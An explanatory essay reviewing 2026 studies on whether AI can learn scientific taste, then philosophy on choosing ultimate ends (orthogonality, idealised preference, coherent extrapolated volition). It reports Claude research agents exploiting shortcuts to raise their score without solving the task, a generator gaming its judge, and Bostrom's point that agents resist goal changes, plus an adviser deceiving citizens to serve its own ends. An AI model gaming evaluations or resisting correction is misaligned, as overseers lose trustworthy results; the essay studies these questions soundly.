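*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the expected total number of citations it will receive over all future years. On this definition, a model has good judgment if it can tell which of two papers from the same field and period will have more impact.

To train such a model, Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield that came out at about the same time. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they excluded a pair with 100 and 80 citations because the gap is only 20% of 100. This left 720,341 pairs.

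The judge, a language model, read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and named a winner. It made several attempts at each pair and earned a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then strengthened the attempts that beat the average of their group, in proportion to

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation)

If six of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

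The main test used 1,000 new pairs with clearer winners, which had at least twice as many citations as the losers and at least 32 more. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was correct both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model, scored 81.6% and did better than the trained model in computer science. A one-point gap on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, so GPT-5.4 seems to be about as good at this without special training.

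The judge might have learned shortcuts, such as which topics were fashionable in 2023. Tong and colleagues therefore tested it under other conditions:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores instead of citations | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
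| All fields, after training on computer science alone | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |

The test with reviewers' scores was fairly easy, because it used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of the ratings. Two more tests used pairs linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on very similar topics. Training still added 8 to 12 points, so the judge wasn't just recognising famous professors or popular subjects.

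This is good evidence that a machine can learn to predict how a field will receive a paper, but it doesn't settle whether that ability amounts to taste. In one example, the judge compared a paper on an optimisation method with one on generating training data, and correctly picked the optimisation paper based on the publication dates, the topics and "citation momentum". Those are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they are poor reasons to work on a problem for three years.

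Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues concede that citations are an imperfect measure, and that some papers attract few at first and become influential much later. The judge would have learned to rank such a paper below its rival.

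### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair of proposals, and a proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so training doesn't require an absolute scale for how good an idea is. With eight proposals there are 28 comparisons, and a proposal that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

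After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two generators beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. But a generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge also won 73% of the time. Since an even match would be 50%, about 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement required no learning from citations.

The evidence here is weaker than for the judge, because a panel of three language models picked the better ideas and nobody carried any of them out. An idea can be picked because it reads like the abstract of an influential paper.

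Citations reflect the combined preferences of thousands of scientists, which may differ from any one person's priorities. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) learns from one researcher at a time. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions to train a small idea generator.

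The predictions were fairly accurate. When the first PhD researcher had rated two ideas differently, the model trained on that person's ratings identified the favourite 77% of the time. The model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 54%. For the second researcher, the figures were 80% and 46%. Models trained on either person's ratings predicted the other's about 75% of the time, so these two people had more in common with each other than with Haiku. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model trained on Haiku's ratings also read a literature review.)

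The generated ideas did less well. The two researchers compared ideas from their own tailored generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and preferred the tailored idea in 36 of 60 cases. Choosing at random would produce at least 36 such preferences about 8% of the time.

Gu and colleagues also added a separate check on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Without this check, one generator aimed mainly for a high predicted rating from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters. Terra chose the ideas from the version with the check in 69 of 76 comparisons. So a generator can learn to produce ideas that are predicted to suit a judge's taste but that the judge wouldn't choose.

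### Comparing proposals with what a field did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of AI agents with those of whole research communities. They had agents write proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with the papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

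One measure of what the agents read is how much a proposal's citations overlap with a human paper's. If the proposal cites 20 papers, the human paper cites 30, and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 40 different papers, or 25%. The other measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then checks which headings match between a human paper and the proposals most similar to it.

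Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. Each heading has the weight −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading. The weight is 2 if one paper in four agrees with another, and 4 if only one in sixteen does.

Two people rarely have the same idea either, so Zhong and colleagues scored the human papers against one another to set a "human level". For ideas, that level was only 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. In absolute terms, their proposals covered only about 2% of the weighted content of the human papers.

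Timing may explain some of this gap. People writing in 2026 could react to the same new results, which would make their papers more alike, while the agents could search only the older literature. But four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of the new papers in training. These four matched fewer human ideas than the two older models, at 14% of the human level against 26%. Writing more proposals didn't help much. Scores levelled off well below the human level even when the researchers let the agents write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times the usual number.

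The table shows the share of human papers on automated research that had a match under each heading, either among other human papers or among proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with assigned topics. The gap between the two shares was widest in the details.

| Heading | Other human papers | DeepSeek proposals | Proposals as a share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 3.4% | 18% |
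| Motivation | 38.3% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3% |

Some large language models use only a few of their many components for each piece of text, and fetching those components slows them down. A human team retrained the part of the model that selects components so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI agent identified the same problem but proposed predicting which components the model would need next, without changing the model.

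Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI's main weakness is turning a known direction into a concrete approach, rather than finding directions. This would mean that AI is closer to human ability in choosing what to work on than in deciding how to do it.

The human-written papers on automated research dealt with 200 different tasks. Agents covered 192 of these or similar tasks when the researchers assigned them topics and let them read one another's proposals, but only 36 when they were told just the field. Much of the breadth came from the assigned topics, so the study provides little evidence that agents choose research directions well on their own.

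Resembling human research also doesn't make a proposal good. Eleven reviewers rated 192 human papers and AI proposals without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout's proposals got the lowest ratings, although it had matched the most human ideas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, though below them for feasibility and expected success.

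Across all models, the proposals scored 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers scored 71. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, at 47. Zhong and colleagues infer that these ideas were mostly weak rather than good ones people had overlooked. That is plausible, but reviewers suspected AI in 86% of proposal reviews, which may have lowered the scores. The human papers also came from projects people had already finished and thought worth publishing.

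### Choosing between two directions

Trehan and Chopra tested the choice of direction more directly. They took 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026 and summarised each project's goal and results. A model then had to choose between two next steps, one that the paper's own authors had recommended and one from a similar paper.

One project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. Its authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as ways to follow citations. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Both options seem reasonable, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as the correct answer.

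Each of eight models saw all 80 pairs in both orders. They picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%. In the rest, the model's choice changed with the order. Ten people who tried some of the pairs agreed with the authors 61% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the models' results because each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50%, compared with 25% for the models.

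In 80% of the pairs, a standard text-similarity tool rated the authors' direction as closer in meaning to the project summary than the other option. A program that always picked the more similar option, which requires no taste, would therefore have agreed with the authors more often than any of the models did.

When Trehan and Chopra reworded the question, the models kept most of their preferences for the alternative direction. At least four of the eight models shared such a preference on 24 of the 80 pairs, and they often favoured scaling a method up or testing how widely it applied. If many laboratories let similar models choose their next projects, research could shift toward the same kinds of work.

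In one variation, the models had to predict what the authors would choose. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro then switched to the authors' direction more often than under the other rewordings. A model can give different answers to "What should this project do next?" and "What would these people do next?" Someone who delegates the choice of projects to a model would need to decide which question to ask.

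### Why agreement can't show that AI is better

Experts often disagree about which research is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals that a language model had written. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal.

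Baig and colleagues then let researchers discuss their ratings in pairs and revise them. They kept only judgments that someone held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

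A low score like this is much easier to interpret than a high one. If experts largely agree on a pair and a model does little better than guessing, the model is probably missing something that the experts see.

Suppose a panel picks the better of two proposals with probability *p*, and its picks become the answer key. A judge who picks the better one with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are independent of the panel's, will agree with the panel with probability

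*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

If the panel is right 75% of the time, three possible judges would score as follows:

| Judge | Picks the better proposal | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the panel | 75% | 100% |
| A second panel, equally good but independent | 75% | 62.5% |
| A judge who is always right | 100% | 75% |

The perfect judge scores 25 points below the copy because its answers differ from the answer key whenever the panel made a mistake. A model that scored 75% would agree with the panel more often than a second panel does. But the score can't distinguish a model that judges better than people from one that imitates the panel's opinions, including its mistakes.

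Choosing pairs of proposals on which experts agree makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the disputed cases, where judgment better than people's would be most useful. Someone would have to fund both proposals in a disputed pair and compare the results to settle which was better.

Citations avoid part of this problem, because scientists decide whether to cite a paper after it has appeared. A model could score higher than human experts at predicting citations, but the score would measure only how well it predicts what scientists cite.

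### Judging by how the work turned out

Anthropic's test of how well Claude chooses the next step in research comes closer to measuring success. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would do at that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

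Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher could have done better. In a footnote, the company reports the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure shows who would choose better over a whole project, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. If a share *d* of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model wins

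0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the comparisons. This reaches one half only when *d* is about 68%. Anthropic's researchers would have to be on the wrong track more than two thirds of the time before replacing all their choices with the model's would win more often than it lost. This is a rough estimate, since the 20% isn't a separate figure for the best model and many real moments lie somewhere between a detour and a strong move.

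A more promising arrangement would use the model only when the researcher is going wrong, but she doesn't know when that is, or she would already have changed course.

The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, and the second set of moments makes it less likely that the Claude model acting as judge simply favours suggestions from models like itself. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict where they would have led. The test also covers only steps within a session, such as how to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and not whether the problem was worth the session.

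Carrying out ideas can change their ranking. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared ideas from people and from language models in a study with more than 100 natural language processing researchers. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary of this work and its 2025 follow-up, the models' ideas had an advantage at first, but it narrowed once people carried out the ideas. The models were older, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows that expert opinions of an idea that hasn't been carried out can be misleading. Experiments like Tong and colleagues' rely on opinions from language models instead.

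*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two good papers that hadn't yet been published, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and found no substantial progress on the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already found their own answer may undervalue a different one. The outcome still fits the pattern in *IdeaTaste*. The agents already had a question that people thought worth asking, but they struggled to turn it into a productive line of research.

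### Whether cheap trials can replace taste

Good taste in problems may matter less if agents can try everything. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas are rare in AI and that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The pace then depends mainly on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly.

An automated system can make up for poor taste in research ideas by trying more of them. Suppose a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work 20% of the time. If she tries ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A system whose ideas work only 2% of the time needs 111 tries for the same chance, but its poor taste hardly matters if each try costs a few dollars.

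The calculation assumes that everyone can recognise an idea that works. Suppose instead that the test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. The researcher would average 2 real successes and 0.4 false ones, so about 83% of the ideas that pass would be good. The system would average 2.2 real successes and 5.4 false ones, so only about 29% would be good. Running more trials makes up for poor taste only if the test is reliable enough for the number of ideas being tested.

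Anthropic's best example of this is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

Success had a clear measure, the share of the performance gap recovered:

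(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents came up with their own hypotheses and experiments, and some succeeded with approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. This supports running cheap trials, because researchers choosing by taste might never have tried those approaches.

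The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents had about seven times as many hours, if the two researchers worked eight hours a day, and because the researchers were adapting methods from earlier papers rather than looking for new ones. Even so, the difference in results is large, and hiring people for 800 hours would have cost far more than $22 an hour.

People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. In one version of the experiment, they also gave each agent a different research direction to start from. In another, agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. So some human choice of direction helped, even though each trial took few resources.

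The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they worked out which model had probably written each solution and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts beforehand. Limiting how often the agents could check their score prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten checks in hundreds of hours.

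Some of the gains didn't carry over to other settings. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's regular training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents started with.

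Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Someone needs to find measures that agents can improve on without cheating or overfitting. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. Other researchers had already decided that those failures mattered and chosen how to measure them.

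Choosing a measure also takes taste, and trials help less with that choice. If agents can raise a score within days, a laboratory that picks a poor measure will quickly get very good at the wrong thing. To discover this, it needs another way to tell whether the work was worthwhile.

Many trials also can't be made quick or inexpensive. Anthropic itself points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A hospital choosing between two ten-year research programmes can't run 111 of them and keep the best.

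Even when trials are easy to run, people may not have time to follow up on the results. Anthropic says that working with capable models has led its employees to produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Because trials are easy to run there, choosing the right small experiment matters less, but the company has many more projects to choose between.

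## Whether ultimate ends can be chosen better or worse

A laboratory with more projects than it can pursue can at least ask which of them would bring the most cures, if cures are what it wants. It is harder to see how anyone could check the decision to want cures. People want them mainly for the sake of longer and healthier lives, and most people want those for no further reason. Once a choice comes down to ultimate ends like these, there may be nothing left to get right. One argument concludes from this that AI can't beat people at choosing them:

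1. Someone can be better than others at a task only if it has a standard of success that doesn't depend on the performer's own choice.
2. The choice of ultimate ends has no such standard.
3. So AI can't be better than people at choosing ultimate ends.

Premise 1 seems right. Suppose Anna throws darts at a bare wall and then draws a target around each one. She hits the bullseye every time, but that doesn't make her good at darts.

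But the standard only has to be independent of the performer, so it can depend on someone else. A cook who makes lunch for Anna's grandmother can do it well or badly, even if the only standard is what the grandmother likes. So premise 2 might be true of an AI system that picks ends for itself but false of one that picks ends for people.

On almost any view, ultimate ends can be judged by whether they are consistent with one another. If Anna wants her children to live near her and also wants them to live wherever they like, she may not be able to have both, and a machine could spot such conflicts better than she can. But a huge number of different sets of ends are consistent. The interesting version of premise 2 is that there is no standard beyond consistency for choosing among them.

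An imaginary country can afford one great public project in the next thirty years. It could develop medicine that slows ageing and gives everyone about ten more healthy years, or it could build submarines, telescopes and crewed bases to explore parts of the deep sea and the solar system that nobody has ever seen. The citizens value both long life and discovery for their own sake, and they ask an AI system which project to choose. Whether the system could give them a better answer than their own depends on what makes an end worth having.

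### Reason and the ends people already have

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people use reason to find out what is true and what leads to what, but that their aims come from desire. A desire can rest on a false belief, and a person can choose means that won't work. But Hume thought that once she has her facts right, none of her preferences is contrary to reason, even if she would rather see the whole world destroyed than have her finger scratched.

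Bernard Williams developed a more flexible version in his essay *Internal and External Reasons*. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol, even if he believes it contains gin. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, so people can acquire new aims, but only ones that develop from something they already care about.

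On this view, premise 2 is true of a system that has no desires yet and must choose its ultimate ends from nothing, but false of the system that advises the country, because the citizens' desires are a standard that the system didn't set. The system might find that many supporters of exploration mainly want the jobs, which the medical project would also bring, or that many people dread a longer life because they wrongly expect to spend the extra years in bed. But if the citizens still disagree after all such corrections, there is no further fact for a more intelligent adviser to discover.

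An agent also has difficulty judging new ultimate ends when it has only its old ones to judge them by. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. A country that cared only about long life would reject exploration because of the years of life lost to it. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with the final goal of becoming more compassionate. He observes that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If so, an AI system might know a person's final goals better than she does.

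### What the orthogonality thesis implies

Bostrom argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to adopt good ends on its own. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A highly intelligent system could, for instance, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom accepts some minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

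Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act supports the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that learning more won't produce new goals. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would move it. Or it might work so differently from people that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist both in theory and as physical systems.

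The thesis gives the country a good reason not to assume that its adviser has good ends just because the adviser plans well. It doesn't show that ends can't be better or worse. Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which leaves out any skill at judging ends.

Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that such a man could still be an excellent planner. So people can accept the orthogonality thesis whether or not they think ends can be bad.

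The thesis also leaves open how well an AI system could identify good ends without sharing them. A historian can explain what a medieval monk ought to do by the monk's own standards without wanting to do any of it. The country's adviser might know which project is better but recommend the other to serve its own ends. The citizens therefore have to worry about the adviser's motives as well as its skill.

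### If ends can be right or wrong

Moral realists believe that some ends are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a view of this kind held by the philosopher James Griffin, that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On such a view, desires can be judged by the value of what is desired, so premise 2 is false. There may be a fact about whether ten more years of life for everyone matter more than a first look at another world.

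An AI system could then inquire into ends better than people do, because it could consider more arguments than any person has time for and notice when people treat similar cases differently. It might also have less at stake in this choice than citizens who would like to live to 110. But its advantages in other kinds of reasoning might not carry over to reasoning about ends. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superb at instrumental reasoning and still lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts.

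Even if the system were a better inquirer, people would have trouble recognising this. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse, anyone can look up and check. But suppose the system recommends exploration, and most citizens are appalled at giving up ten years of life for it. Their reaction could be the same whether the system has understood something they haven't or has made a mistake.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people in the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. Their horror would be a bad reason to prevent the next two centuries of change. People today may be just as poor at judging a future they find repellent, though some repellent futures really are bad. Yudkowsky suggests trusting a system only after seeing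 that it works better than oneself. That is sensible, but following it here would require a way to tell which judgments about ends are better.

People can partly judge the system's advice by checking its reasons, just as a student can often follow a proof she could never have found. If the adviser points out that the citizens have ignored everyone not yet born, they may agree that this was a mistake and reconsider. But this works only if they can assess each step themselves, and disagreements about ultimate ends often arise from a step that one side finds obvious and the other rejects. Researchers who test AI moral judgment against people's verdicts face the same problem.

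### What people would want if they knew more

People who reject desire-independent facts about value can still think that our actual desires are sometimes mistaken. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. Marrying him wouldn't be good for her. Many philosophers therefore appeal to idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if she were better informed and more consistent.

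In an influential version, Peter Railton asks what a person would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors. He asks about her actual self because the two selves need different things. An Anna who knew everything would not need Portuguese lessons, but she might well want the actual Anna to take some. Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action, and expects that fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If he is right, the country's question may have one answer; otherwise, the answer may differ from citizen to citizen.

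*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) explains part of the appeal of linking a person's good to her own motivations. If her good had nothing to do with them, it would be puzzling why she should take any interest in it. Idealised preference keeps this link and still gives premise 2 a clear answer, because what the citizens would want if they knew more doesn't depend on what the adviser chooses. An AI system that knows a great deal about medicine, oceans and people could work out what they would want better than the citizens themselves.

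David Enoch doubts that defenders of this view have a good reason to idealise anything. People change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, Enoch argues, correcting desires makes sense only if they are meant to track a value that exists independently of them, which would be realism. He exempts philosophers who offer informed desire as a replacement for a confused everyday idea of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent defenders do this.

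Sobel also replies directly that someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream should first rinse the toothpaste out of her mouth. Rinsing gives her a better idea of what each flavour is like, which is useful even if a flavour is her favourite only because she likes it best. The reply seems convincing for ice cream, but it works for the country only if it is possible to know what a whole way of life is like and so compare it with another.

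### The trouble with ideal advisers

Sobel himself had called this approach unworkable fifteen years earlier in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument. Some things about a life may be learnable only by living it, so the fully informed adviser would have to live all the candidate lives. If she lives them in sequence, what she learned in the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. After forty years on a base near Saturn, for example, she can't find out what it is like to have never left home. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict each time, and someone has to combine the verdicts.

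Sobel also raised a deeper worry, which Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations the ideal adviser no longer has help shape how people value things. Much of the appeal of exploration, for instance, is that nobody knows what is out there. An adviser who already knew everything couldn't be curious about it, so it is unclear why her indifference should count against exploring.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone could compare a secular life with a religious one, or a life in the arts with one in business, when each would make her a different person. Norlin (1995) reviews Rosati's two main objections, one of which is that the ideal adviser may lack authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, but if that person has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her.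 Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. A life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of determined obtuseness, gives a person a new personality in a way that trying licorice ice cream does not. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

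In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Peter Baumann (2018) discusses a related difficulty, which is that big decisions often change the standards a person later uses to judge them. Suppose the adviser correctly predicts that 90% of the citizens will be glad of the medical project if they choose it, and that 90% will be glad of exploration if they choose that. These predictions don't help them choose. Baumann argues that in such cases a person may have no reason to choose one option over the other.

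Defenders have several replies. Norlin thinks Rosati shows the ideal adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He and Murphy suggest that the objections may apply only to accounts that demand complete information. An adviser who knew everything the actual person could know would be less alien to her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among her motivations, so a tactless person who wishes she were kinder would have some reason to listen to an empathetic version of herself. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the assumption that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it.

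Gwern's own reply, probably the most important one for AI, is that the adviser doesn't have to be free of mistakes. Sobel and Rosati challenge idealised preference as a definition of what is good for someone, and a definition that depends on an impossible being has a serious problem. But an AI system only needs a decent estimate of what is good for someone. It could advise the citizens about old age without having lived through it, just as a surgeon can advise a patient about an operation the surgeon has never had.

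However, if one informed version of a citizen would choose the medical project and another would choose exploration, nobody can predict what she would want, because there is no single answer. Some defenders propose simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and make trades, but then whoever writes the voting rules may decide the result. One reader of Gwern's post accepts the disagreement and suggests treating the two lives as incomparable. The adviser could then only report that the informed selves disagree.

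### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky applied idealised preference to humanity as a whole. His paper starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in another sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*, as distinct from his decision. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what people would agree on wanting "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should begin by working this out and acting on it.

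He identified three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action. In the country's case, there would be *spread* if the citizens' informed wishes could easily go either way, and *muddle* if they would long for adventure while at home and for home as soon as they left. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the citizens as they are now.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a mild, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but a simple one would multiply the percentage of people who hold a preference by its strength. If 60% of citizens prefer longer lives with a strength of 1, 10% prefer exploration with a strength of 8, and the rest don't mind, longer lives score 60 and exploration scores 80. If the explorers' preference is muddled and its weight is halved, its score falls to 40 and longer lives win, so whoever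 sets the discount for muddle decides which project is pursued.

Yudkowsky wanted the system to require much more agreement to push people toward something than to hold them back from a mistake. In his example, a distant future humanity has an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That chance wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the paper, he decided that such rules might not belong in the initial procedure, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one.

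In this plan, an AI system does much of what people would normally call choosing ends. Yet Yudkowsky considers it an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god". He expects people to vote directly once they are wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the system should leave options open, "waiting for our decision". For example, if informed citizens could decide for or against exploration, it should leave the choice to them. Yudkowsky doubts that a grand theory of what people should care about exists, and thinks they will have to find the answer "by making the decision".

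The programmers would still make some large choices at the start, including whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He relies on the system to revise the procedure if people would want that, or to shut itself down if they wouldn't want their volitions carried out. Nobody has built such a system, and he describes its central step as doing "something complicated". The proposal describes what one might ask an AI system to work out, but provides no evidence that any system could do so.

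In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. Developers specify a way of finding the right values, rather than the values themselves, and leave much of the work to the AI. He argues that people today are probably wrong about some of what matters, and that writing down their current views would make their errors permanent. Coherent extrapolated volition is one version of the strategy. In another, developers tell the system to find out what is morally right and do it. This would suit a moral realist, but it brings back the problem of telling whether the system has found the answer or made a mistake.

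### Ends that people make their own

On all these views, the right end, if there is one, is already there to discover or predict. Other philosophers believe that people partly make some of their ends right for themselves. Harry Frankfurt argued that caring about something can make it important to the person who cares. Parents don't usually love their daughter because they have compared her with other children and found her the most valuable, so they have no reason to ask an AI system to make that comparison. Frankfurt also thought that people often can't decide at will what to care about, so "choosing" an end is sometimes more like discovering that they are already devoted to it.

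In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) gives choice a larger role. In a hard choice, each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such options need not be equally good. Suppose the citizens judge that neither the medical project nor exploration is better. Then researchers find a way to add six months to the ten extra years. The improved medical project is better than the original, so if the original had been exactly as good as exploration, the improved one would be better than exploration too. But the citizens can still reasonably judge that neither is better, so the two original projects weren't equally good.

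Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. It holds between options that are roughly similar in value but very different in kind. Joseph Raz considers such options incomparable. On either view, even a more intelligent judge couldn't identify one as better.

A sceptic could say that hard choices feel hard only because people don't know enough, so a better-informed AI system might resolve them. Chang replies with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone who has just tasted both knows all she needs to know about which tastes better to her, and can still find that neither does. This seems right for desserts. Chang extends the argument to careers and marriages, but admits that people facing those choices are probably also ignorant of something. For a choice as large as the country's, it would be difficult to tell parity from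 ignorance, and an AI system could be good at finding and filling the gaps in what the citizens know.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks people can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. Someone who could be a lawyer or a philosopher can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and she then has most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same options could commit to the security of law and be just as right. Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* starts from relationships, in which people have reasons to do things for each other that would be bizarre to do for a stranger. Commitment can create reasons only within limits. For example, a person can't give herself a good reason to murder someone by committing to it.

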